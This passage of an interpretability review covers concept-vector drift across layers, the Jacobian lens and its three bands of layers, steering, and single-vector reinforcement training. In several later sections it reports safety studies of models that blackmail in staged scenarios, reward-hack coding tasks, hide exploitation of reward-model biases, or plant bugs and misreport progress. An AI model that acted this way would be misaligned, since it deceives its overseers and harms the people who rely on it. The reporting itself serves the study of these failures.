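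Centred vectors distinguish a concept's texts from the others moderately well. Their AUROC on the input embeddings, before the first layer, is 0.49 to 0.50, no better than guessing. It rises over roughly the first quarter of the network and then stays between 0.72 and 0.79 until the second-to-last layer. No layer on this plateau is clearly best. Gangloff repeated the measurement on 30 random halves of the texts, and in the 32B model the best layer was 24 for ten of them and 60 for the other twenty.

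### How far a direction turns

The concept vectors keep turning between layers 24 and 60, even though the score stays flat. The cosine similarity between a concept's vectors at adjacent layers is 0.88 to 0.90, an angle of 26 to 28 degrees. As the layers get further apart, the similarity decays over about 10 to 11 layers. In the drift formula v_(ℓ+1) = v_ℓ + d, the angle between adjacent layers would be this large if d were at right angles to v_ℓ and about half as long.

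Successive layers must turn the vector in largely different directions. If every layer turned it further in the same plane, it would be at right angles to its starting position after three or four layers. After four layers, its cosine similarity to the starting position is still 0.58 to 0.79, which corresponds to an angle of 54 to 38 degrees.

To see whether the concepts also move relative to one another, Gangloff tabulated the similarities between all pairs of concepts at each layer, then correlated the tables of different layers. The correlations were 0.98 to 0.99. If the vectors for ring and field are close at one layer of the plateau, they are also close at the others, although both have changed direction.

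A rotation in two dimensions has exactly this effect. Let the next layer turn every vector by about 37 degrees:

(x, y) → (0.8x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.8y)

| Concept | Before | After | Cosine with its earlier self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Group | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Metric space | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−1, 0) | 0.8 |

All three directions have turned, but their cosine similarities are still 0.6 for ring and group, −0.8 for ring and metric space, and 0 for group and metric space. Comparing all three shows that the whole space has turned, whereas someone who followed only the ring vector might conclude that the model had revised its concept of a ring.

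### One map for all concepts

In the example, the new positions of ring and group are enough to work out the rotation, which then gives the new position of metric space. Gangloff tried the same with the real vectors, fitting an orthogonal map between two layers on 75% of the concepts and using it to predict the vectors of the remaining 25%. An orthogonal map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. Gangloff compared its predictions with the assumption that each vector stays the same.

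| Cosine with the real vector | No change | Shared map |
|---|---|---|
| One layer later | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Four layers later | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

The map did better in all four models. Squaring the cosines gives the share of a vector that each prediction captures. Four layers on, the map raises this share from between 34% and 62% to between 62% and 83%. The rest is either noise or change specific to the concept.

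Gangloff also built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts picked at random from the whole collection. The vectors averaged from these texts represent no particular concept, but they drifted at the same rate as the vectors for real concepts. Drift therefore doesn't indicate that the model is processing a concept. Gangloff attributes it to the residual stream. The pseudo-concept result and the shared map together are good evidence that much of the drift comes from a change in the network's coordinates.

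The stable relations are harder to interpret because every layer processes the same texts. If the texts about rings happen to be unusually long, their length affects the ring vector at every layer, and therefore its similarity to all the other vectors. Gangloff warns that such shared noise can inflate both the correlations between tables and the success of the map. The concept vectors are fairly noisy. In the middle layers, their split-half reliability, which measures agreement between vectors built from separate halves of a concept's texts, is only about 0.70. Using different texts at each layer would show how much of the stability remains without this shared noise.

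The turning is also uneven. When Gangloff compared vectors from all pairs of layers, the layers fell into three blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of depth in all four models. AUROC stops rising near the first boundary. In the 7B reasoning model, which has 28 layers, the boundaries are near layers 7 and 20. Steering that model worked best between layers 8 and 16, and about half as well at layers 4 and 24, in the outer blocks.

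These results weaken one argument against describing a network's change with a single direction. If training moved activations along one vector at layer 10 and a quite different one at layer 20, the two could still be the same vector in different coordinates. A fair test would carry the layer 10 vector to layer 20 with a map fitted on unrelated concepts, then compute what share of the shift at layer 20 lies along it. Yao and colleagues called for such a map.

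Comparing two directions at the same layer avoids the difficulty, since a shared rotation doesn't change the angle between them. Kocielnik and colleagues compared their risk-taking directions this way, computing similarities within each layer before averaging over layers. The directions for self-report were nearly perpendicular to those for behaviour, and removing one kind left the other with 92% to 102% of its effect.

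### Faster turning where a concept forms

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found much larger rotations and linked them to the layers where a concept takes shape. Henry used 17 concepts, including formality and credibility, in 29 base models, the smallest with 70 million parameters. For each concept, Henry computed difference-in-means directions from matched sentences and a separation score at every layer:

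S(ℓ) = distance between the two averages / typical spread within each group

A concept allocation zone is a stretch of layers around a peak in this score, bounded by the low points on either side. Zones cover the whole depth of the network, and each concept has 2.21 on average.

A concept's direction in the first layer of its dominant zone had a mean cosine similarity of 0.285 with its direction in the last layer of that zone, an angle of about 73 degrees. The similarity was below 0.1 in 15.4% of the 493 combinations of concept and model. Errors in estimating the direction can't explain a change this large, because Henry measured their effect separately and found that they alone would leave a cosine similarity of 0.970.

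Henry's cosine of 0.285 covers a whole zone of layers, while Gangloff's 0.89 covers a single layer, so the two results differ less than they appear to. If each layer multiplied the cosine by 0.9, it would reach 0.285 after about 12 layers. But Henry also found individual layers that turn a direction unusually far. The largest single step in a zone left a cosine of 0.62 on average, which is an angle of about 52 degrees and nearly twice Gangloff's typical angle.

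The drift formula suggests a reason for this. A concept's vector is short when it first forms, so the next layer can turn it a long way. Adding (0, 3) to (1, 0) gives (1, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the original vector. Adding (0, 3) to (10, 0) gives (10, 3), which has a similarity of 0.96 with the original. A direction could therefore turn quickly at first and slowly later, even if every layer contributed equally.

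Henry describes the direction as settling by the end of the zone, but the evidence is mixed. For the 598 zones that ended before the last layer, the average cosine between the direction at the end of the zone and the one a layer later was 0.828, a larger turn than Gangloff found in an average step. Directions taken just after a zone beat those taken at the peak of separation in 69.2% of cases, but they beat those from other layers at matched depth in only 53.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Henry therefore attributes the advantage to being later in the network.

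Henry's noise measurement rules out estimation error as the cause of the large angles, but not a rotation common to all concepts. Directions computed from randomly assembled sets of sentences, like Gangloff's pseudo-concepts, might turn just as fast in the same layers. Until someone tests this, the large angles show that directions change a great deal within a zone, but not that forming the concept causes the change.

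### Do neurons keep the same coordinates?

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme published in the same month as Gangloff's, seems to contradict the idea of changing coordinates. Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis, so a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers.

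The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Each a is a neuron's activation, a number that depends on the text, and each w is a vector fixed in the model's weights. Shone and Dunlap therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

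A concept vector can turn even though every w keeps its meaning. Suppose that, at every layer, the first number of an activation represents algebra and the second represents formal proof. At layer 10, the vector for ring is (1, 0, 0). Neurons in layer 11 respond to the algebra by adding (0, 0.5, 0), because texts about rings tend to contain proofs. The resulting vector, (1, 0.5, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the layer 10 vector. This is as much drift as Gangloff measured, though the coordinates still mean the same things. If the layer increases every concept's second number in proportion to its first, the change is also the same function for all concepts, though not an exact rotation.

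The two findings would conflict if the drift replaced old content instead of adding to it. For example, if (1, 0, 0) meant algebra at layer 10 and French at layer 20, moving a neuron's output between those layers would change its meaning. Shone and Dunlap find that this mostly doesn't happen. So "changing coordinates" here means that the direction carrying most of the information about a concept changes with depth, while the old directions remain more or less usable. Consistent with this, Panickssery's steering vector from layer 13 of Llama 2 also worked at several other layers.

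The studies also judge vectors by different standards. Gangloff looks for the direction that distinguishes texts about a concept, while Shone and Dunlap examine what a vector contributes to the output. A direct comparison would take a concept vector from layer 10 and add it at layer 20, once unchanged and once after applying the shared map. If the unchanged vector steers better, the fixed basis is the more useful description for controlling the model. If the mapped vector steers better, later layers use the rotated direction.

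### Depth and consistency across contexts

Whether a direction turns is a separate question from whether it is the same in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study the second with a mathematical theory. Imagine a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting its average activation for red circles from that for red squares gives one direction for shape, u_red. The blue shapes give another, u_blue. The degree of abstraction is the cosine similarity between them:

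α = cos(u_red, u_blue)

If α is 1, the network uses the same direction to represent shape regardless of colour, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. A probe trained on red shapes then tends to work on blue ones too.

For a two-layer network without non-linear steps, Yang and colleagues solve the whole course of training exactly. The value at the end is

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

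where ν_x describes the inputs and ν_y the outputs the network has to learn. Each ν compares how strongly the data vary with particular combinations of shape and colour with how strongly they vary with shape alone. If both are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. If either is zero, α reaches 1, so clean labels can produce a perfectly consistent direction from messy inputs.

Yang and colleagues extend the theory to networks of any depth and derive that abstraction improves with depth. But they also prove that the numbers after a non-linear step are less abstract than those before it, and they find evidence of the same effect in Google's open language model Gemma 4. The directions for shape can drift from layer to layer while becoming more alike, because a rotation turns u_red and u_blue together.

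Gangloff's data allow a similar measurement in mathematics. A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, and a ring is a semiring in which every element has an additive inverse. If the models had one direction for "has inverses", then group minus monoid and ring minus semiring should point the same way. Over 21 pairs of this kind, differences representing the same added requirement had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.005 to 0.014 for different requirements. Noise lowers these figures, since subtracting two noisy vectors gives an even noisier one. The theory also assumes that the outputs are a function of the two concepts, while a language model learns only to predict text.

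### What the mathematical vectors read

The relations that stay so stable across layers reflect how closely concepts are related. Gangloff drew a graph with arrows from each structure to the more general ones that include it, such as from field to ring. Concepts separated by fewer steps had more similar vectors. But the vectors don't indicate which concept includes the other. Texts about a specific structure scored no higher on the general structures above it than on unrelated structures the same number of steps away.

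The vectors measure what a text is about, which can differ from what is true. For example, the integers form an abelian group (a group in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter), but S₃, the group of rearrangements of three objects, doesn't. Yet texts about S₃ scored higher on the vector for "abelian group". Gangloff's explanation is that S₃ is the standard first example of a group where order does matter, so texts about it are about commutativity. Negating a statement also changes its score little, so "ℤ is not a field" scores much like "ℤ is a field".

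A representation built from word frequencies distinguished the concepts with an AUROC of 0.98, higher than any layer of any model. It also reproduced the distances in the graph, and after Gangloff subtracted what it explained, the vectors no longer reflected those distances. The vocabulary of the texts may therefore account for most of what persists through the layers.

The models' activations contain more information than this. A probe on the last token of statements such as "x is a c" separated true statements from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the 7B model and 0.98 in the 32B model. A difference of averages also worked better with different texts and tokens. Gangloff asked questions of the form "Is x a c?", read the activation at the name of the object, and subtracted the average for objects that aren't examples of c from the average for objects that are. On objects not used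 to build it, this vector reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89.

### Reading vectors and writing vectors

A concept vector of this kind is a reading vector. Gangloff's writing vector is the direction that most raises the score of the concept's name, or of its first token if the name has several. This definition of writing is narrow, since a model can express an idea without naming it. Gangloff finds the direction with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects the model's final activations. The method comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

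For mathematical concepts with one-token names, the reading and writing vectors are nearly at right angles. Their median cosine similarity in the middle of the network was 0.02 in the 7B model and 0.01 in the 32B model, about what one would expect from unrelated directions. Llama had written stories, letters and dialogues for 48 emotions, and the averages for these were 0.06 and 0.09. This is several times higher, but the vectors are still about 85 degrees apart.

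The difference is clearer in a matching test. Gangloff took a concept's reading vector and checked whether, among the writing vectors of 12 concepts, its own was the most similar. Guessing would succeed 8% of the time. These are the results at three layers of the 32B model, which has 64:

| Correct matches | Layer 20 | Layer 40 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 56% | 76% | 87% |
| Mathematical concepts with everyday names, such as ring | 14% | 32% | 83% |
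| Other mathematical concepts | 6% | 19% | 64% |

Reading and writing partly converge for all three groups near the output, but only for emotions in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer.

The mathematical vectors steer poorly, as expected from their small cosines with the writing vectors. Adding a reading vector moves the activation along the writing vector in proportion to the cosine between them. At a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02, the reading vector needs 50 to 100 times the strength of the writing vector to promote the name equally, and the text becomes incoherent long before that strength is reached. For emotions, the factor is 11 to 18.

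Steering did have some effect at strengths between about 0.15 and 0.55 times the typical length of an activation, with a narrower range in the 7B model. In that model, adding the vector for a more general concept to texts about a more specific one raised the frequency of the general concept's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words. On prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", steering added almost nothing about the concept. After steering, the model's own activations on the finished text had moved towards the concept by 0.21 standard deviations, but a second language model, used to judge which text was more about the concept, detected no difference. It did detect a difference when Gangloff inserted one real sentence about the concept, although this moved the activations less, by 0.15 standard deviations. A change in the model's own projection is therefore poor evidence that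 steering has put the concept into the text.

Writing vectors had a much stronger effect, at least on the word itself. Adding a concept's writing vector at fixed positions in existing texts typically made the concept's name the most strongly promoted token. To test whether the vector is necessary, Gangloff interrupted the 7B model's reasoning shortly before it first named a concept and removed the writing vector from the tokens it wrote next. The model then used the word 33 to 41 percentage points less often than when Gangloff removed another concept's writing vector. The continuations stayed coherent and expressed the same idea in other words, so the vector passed the test for the concept's name but not for the concept itself.

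### Emotion vectors

Gangloff compares the mathematical vectors with the emotion vectors in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), where Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied 171 emotions. In one scenario, steering at a strength of 0.05, in a unit similar to Gangloff's, raised the model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. At that strength, steering with the mathematical vectors didn't even change the projection onto those same vectors. Gangloff calls the comparison only indicative, because the models, layers and measured effects all differ.

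A cosine of 0.09 with the name of an emotion wouldn't explain such a change by itself, and the model can blackmail someone without writing the name. Gangloff suggests that the difference comes from the next words in the texts used to make the vectors. An angry text differs from a calm one in tone, which affects nearly every word that could come next. Texts about rings and texts about metric spaces both often continue with "so", "let" or "therefore", so the average activation for rings contains little that would push the output towards rings. If this is right, techniques with their own vocabulary should be easier to steer towards. Proof by induction would be a good first test, because texts about it regularly contain phrases such as "base case".

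## Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the Jacobian lens: three bands of layers

Gangloff took the writing vectors for mathematical concepts from the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. The lens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary at every layer, so it allows a concept's direction to change from layer to layer. An account based on a single honesty or refusal vector has to assume that the direction stays the same. Most of the experiments used the chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so their layer numbers are percentages of depth.

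### The logit lens and its assumption

The older logit lens, which Billa used to predict where steering works, treats an activation from any layer as if it had come from the last one:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

W_U is the output matrix, with one row per token; norm rescales the activation; and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if all the later layers added nothing. This is informative only if all layers share coordinates, so that "spider" has roughly the same direction at layer ℓ as at the output. Directions turn a good deal with depth, so this assumption should fail first in the layers furthest from the output. This happened on a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on the unstated intermediate "Mars". The logit lens gave both words in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% of depth.

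One remedy is the tuned lens, which learns a linear map at each layer that reproduces the model's final prediction. On the same prompt, it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards and mostly missed "Mars". Because it learns to predict the answer from anything that correlates with it, its output reveals little about what an activation contains at a given layer.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

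Gurnee and colleagues start from the effect of a small change. Suppose somebody adds a tiny vector ε to the activation of token t at layer ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later tokens. At a token t′, which is either t or a later one, the final activation changes by approximately

(∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)) ε

The derivative is a matrix called the Jacobian. On a single prompt, it mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to do with the concept. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues average over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

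J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

The new lens is then the logit lens with one extra step:

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the lens vectors, which are the writing vectors that Gangloff used.

A toy model with two numbers per activation shows what the Jacobian lens approximates. Its remaining layers turn an activation (x, y) into (x, y + max(0, x − 1)), and the second number of the result is the score for "spider". The activation (4, 0) becomes (4, 3), so "spider" scores 3, but the logit lens gives it 0. The derivative of the score with respect to x is 1 when x exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. If x exceeds 1 in half of the texts, the derivative averages 0.5 and the lens vector for "spider" is (0.5, 1). The Jacobian lens then gives a score of 2 for (4, 0) and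 0.25 for (0.5, 0), while the true scores are 3 and 0.

In six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens found the concept more reliably than either of the other lenses. The difference is visible even in Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the method, applied the Jacobian and logit lenses to this model on a text about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

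Most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including words the model might say later, so shared coordinates may not be the main reason for the gap. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points to a version of the lens that counts only effects on the current token. This version did only slightly better than the logit lens on the reviewed paper's tests, though it apparently still gives more readable results in earlier layers.

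### Three bands

The lens vectors measure drift relative to the output. In roughly the first third of the network, a token's lens vector is nearly at right angles to its row in the output matrix. The cosine similarity between the two rises from near zero to about 0.7 between about 38% and 58% of depth, and approaches 1 in the last few layers.

To look for bands, Gurnee and colleagues tabulated the similarities between the lens vectors at each layer and compared the tables of different layers. The layers fell into three blocks:

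| Band | Depth | Typical readout |
|---|---|---|
| Early ("sensory") | up to about 38% | Mostly noise |
| Middle ("workspace") | about 38% to 92% | Concepts the model could put into words |
| Final ("motor") | above about 92% | The next token |

These bands needn't match Gangloff's three blocks, which came from comparing each concept's direction between layers.

An experiment with copying shows the difference between the middle and final bands. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while writing "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", the lens gave "orange" across a range of middle layers and then, in the last layers, "edly", the rest of the word. Other measurements change at similar depths. In the middle band, a few words stand out from the rest of the vocabulary, and the top word often stays the same over neighbouring tokens. The lens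 predicts the next token poorly until the final layers, where its accuracy jumps.

These measurements all depend on the lens, so the early band could be a failure of the method. The lens is an averaged first-order approximation, and it has the most computation to approximate when it starts near the input. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that early layers may contain concepts in a form the lens can't read.

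They therefore also tested for a boundary without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors e_A and e_B for two countries:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

At each layer, they measured how far the activation lay between its values for the two pure inputs. In early layers, it moved gradually as α increased. From about 38% of the network's depth, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. Most of this sharpening happened between 21% and 42% of depth, so the boundary is real but spans about a fifth of the network.

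The name "workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which selected information becomes available to many specialised processes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop that theory, proposed a test with graded inputs because the brain also shows this kind of sudden transition. In the brain, signals circulate in loops over time, while a transformer's layers run once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that depth could take the place of time, since successive layers can carry out successive steps. This substitution makes the comparison more plausible, but it doesn't predict how many bands there should be or where their boundaries should lie.

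Other models may not have three bands. When Nanda and two colleagues built the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, they found four or five overlapping bands, less distinct than Sonnet's. Gurnee and colleagues also mention models with more gradual transitions, and say that sampling only some layers made the boundaries look sharper. Others had already used a lens to find stages of processing. *J-Space* adds that earlier papers had traced hidden two-step reasoning and planned rhymes, and says the main advance is a method that takes little compute, needs no labelled examples and gives every direction a name.

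### Less than a tenth of the variance

There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so some combination of them can reproduce any activation. It is more informative to measure how much a few of them can reproduce. Gurnee and colleagues approximate each activation by a sum of a few lens vectors with non-negative weights, and call the set of all such sums the J-space. Beyond about 25 vectors, another lens vector helped no more than a random one. A sum of that many lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions did.

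A swap tests what this small part does. It measures how much of two lens vectors an activation contains and exchanges the amounts:

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V has the two lens vectors as its columns, and c holds the amount of each. The swap turns an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" into one with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and leaves the rest unchanged. It changed Sonnet's completion of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

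To compare the lens vectors with the rest of the activation, Gurnee and colleagues built difference-in-means vectors for intermediate concepts and split each one in two. The part made of lens vectors typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. They then swapped concepts along each part separately, on 90 prompts:

| What they swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The two words' lens vectors | 60% |
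| The lens part of the difference-in-means vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its normal values | 6% |

The remainder contains most of the variance but has less than half the effect, and most of that effect depends on later layers writing the concept back into the lens part. This suggests, as did the first section's example with the admitted mistake, that the share of an activation along a direction can be a poor measure of that direction's importance.

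Swaps fail for some kinds of concept. Replacing one country with another changed the answer correctly in 42 of 48 cases, across questions about capitals, languages and continents, but swapping number words never worked at normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it doesn't represent them along the lens vectors for those words.

### The same concept at different depths

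The lens can also show the order of steps in a calculation. While Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the readout at about 71% of depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order with difference-in-means vectors, which don't involve the lens. Replacing 21 with another number changed the answer only when they did it at around 71% of depth, and replacing 42 only at around 79%. Nanda finds this convincing for Claude, but the group's own tests of arithmetic and rhyme on Qwen failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model.

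A concept can have different functions at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet on 63 items, removing the lens vector of the concept each one implied. In one item, a text mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and Sonnet had to name either the country the text implied or a different one. Removing the vector between 75% and 92% of depth made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. When they removed it between 38% and 54%, the model could still name France, but when told to name another country, it said "France" about five times as often as before. The early vector seems to help the model avoid the word, and the later one to help it say the word. No single vector for the whole network could describe both effects.

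They also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was likely to write next. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely dropped. The model translated and wrote sonnets worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its performance on math problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to keep in its activations.

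### Before and after post-training

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a post-trained model and its base model. In one prompt, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a normal dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the post-trained model's readout contained "safe" and "maximum" for the lower dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. The base model's readout was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, the warnings appeared in the base model only once it began writing its response.

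Small sets of prompts about bereavement, other hazards and answers the model had to withhold gave the same pattern. A possible explanation is that a base model needs its activations on the user's words to predict what the user will write next. After post-training, the model no longer has to make that prediction, so it could use those activations to prepare its own reply.

Post-training also made words that seem to comment on the model's own behaviour more common in the readout. The model was told to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept. Both before and after post-training, it copied the sentence correctly, but the concept still appeared in the readout. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 17% of trials before post-training and 93% after, and "damn" in 30% and 82%. Gurnee and colleagues only tentatively interpret this as self-monitoring, because the words could be a reaction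 to the instruction rather than to the failure to follow it.

The lens can also track changes across several stages of training. One model was first trained on documents about cheating in programming tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and finally went through safety training. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were almost absent from a comparison model's readout at the start of its response. In the trained model, they were already common after the document stage, became more common after reinforcement learning, and partly declined after safety training. Another model had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score answers during training, and to hide this from users. Its readout included "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither word. Nanda was impressed by this second result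 but warns that such narrow training may keep the subject active in a model all the time, which would make the model easier to catch than a real case.

These comparisons show which words became more prominent. They don't measure what share of the shift between two models lies along the lens vectors, and they can't separate changes in the activations from changes in how later layers use them.

### Training a model on reflections it never writes

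If a model reasons with things it could say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it acts when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Haiku 4.5 with a method called counterfactual reflection training. They started 10,000 tasks with the model, stopped each at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the answers, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how its models should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then removed the principles and fine-tuned the model on the answers alone, so training never rewarded any particular action in the tasks.

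In the first evaluation, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly planted one, and the model had to write a progress report. In the second, the system prompt contained a concealed instruction to deceive, such as overstating a client's legal risk to increase fees. Nobody asked the model to reflect. Another language model scored the responses for dishonesty from 0 to 1. After training, words including "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the middle layers before the model wrote anything. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the lens vectors for such words, 176 in the first evaluation and 63 in the second:

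| Average dishonesty | Planted bug | Concealed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model without the vectors | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model without the vectors | 0.22 | 0.23 |

For the planted bug, removal eliminated nearly all of the gain, reducing the difference between the models from 0.18 to 0.03. The second result is weaker than the trained model's 0.18 rise suggests, because the original model's score also rose by 0.10, so the difference fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of that improvement must depend on something other than the 63 vectors.

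Removing vectors might also change a model's behavior just by making certain words harder to write. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet read a staged scenario that invited blackmail. Blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 attempts. Nanda objects that the removal may simply stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, which then changes the rest of its response. Similarly, a model that can't easily write "honestly" or "truth" may be less likely to confess to planting a bug, whatever it was representing beforehand. A useful further test would be to add the same vectors to the original Haiku and see whether they are enough to make it more honest.

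### Words, small changes and averages

The lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is two tokens in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens from difference-in-means vectors. They averaged activations from texts that stop just before a word w, subtracted the average for all words, and corrected for how strongly the activations usually vary in each direction:

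t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. If activations followed a bell curve in every direction and the probability of w depended on nothing else, the formula would give approximately the same vector as the Jacobian lens. Neither condition really holds, but the formula suggests one reason reading and writing vectors can differ so much. For example, if a difference-in-means vector is (10, 1) and activations have a variance of 100 in the first number and 1 in the second, the corrected vector is (0.1, 1), almost 80 degrees from the original. The template lens handled long words about as well as short ones, but like the tuned lens it sometimes gave the final answer too early.

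The other two limits come from the derivation. A derivative describes the effect of a very small push, but steering uses large ones, and the effect can change with strength. Hewitt's vector, for example, produced four behaviours at four strengths. The lens also averages over contexts, so effects of opposite sign cancel. If a push raises a word's score in half of the texts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average is zero and the lens misses the direction, even though it matters in every text.

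## Reasoning training imitated by one added vector

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the directions behind Haiku's improvement after counterfactual reflection training had changed its weights. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) instead froze every weight of a language model, added a vector to its residual stream, and trained only that vector to make the model better at mathematics. If this works nearly as well as ordinary training, then adding a constant vector can achieve much of what ordinary training does.

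### Learning a vector from right and wrong answers

Developers usually make a "reasoning model" by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from example texts. Sinii and colleagues had the model write 16 solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Training then changes the vector s according to

change in s ∝ average of (r − b) · ∇ₛ log p(solution | problem, s)

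Here r is a solution's reward, b is the average reward of the 16 solutions, and the gradient ∇ₛ points towards vectors that make the solution more probable. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are correct. Then b is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training changes the vector to make the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem doesn't change the vector.

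The vector starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. Training uses no chosen concept, no pair of contrasting texts and no examples of good solutions. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, the vector has 3,584 numbers, while the model has over seven billion weights, all frozen.

### One layer against all layers

Sinii and colleagues trained one vector for each layer of Qwen and of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each in a separate run. They compared this with training vectors at all layers together and with training every weight. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the layer numbers start from 0.

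| Average accuracy, sampled answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| One vector, last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| One vector, best layer | 40.1% (layer 16) | 24.7% (layer 9) |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The best single vector recovered about 87% of the gain from full training in Qwen and 88% in Llama. The result in Qwen didn't depend on one particular layer, since most layers scored between 35% and 40%. The main exceptions, apart from the last layer, were layers 23 and 24, at about 21%. Sinii and colleagues traced their low scores to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, because a vector trained just after that step did about as well as the vector trained for layer 25.

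Much of what the vectors learned must be to make the model less erratic, which has little to do with mathematics. The scores in the table come from sampling, where the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so an unlikely token can ruin a solution. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, untrained Qwen scores 24.8% and untrained Llama 21.5%. For Llama, that closes two thirds of the gap between the untrained model's sampled score and the fully trained model's score.

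That would also explain why no single vector matched the full set under sampling. With greedy decoding, which removes the randomness, several single vectors caught up. A vector at layer 15 of Qwen scored 43.9%, against 42.6% for vectors at every layer and 46.0% for full training. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training one vector can find the right mechanism, but that the vector can't concentrate the probabilities enough on its own.

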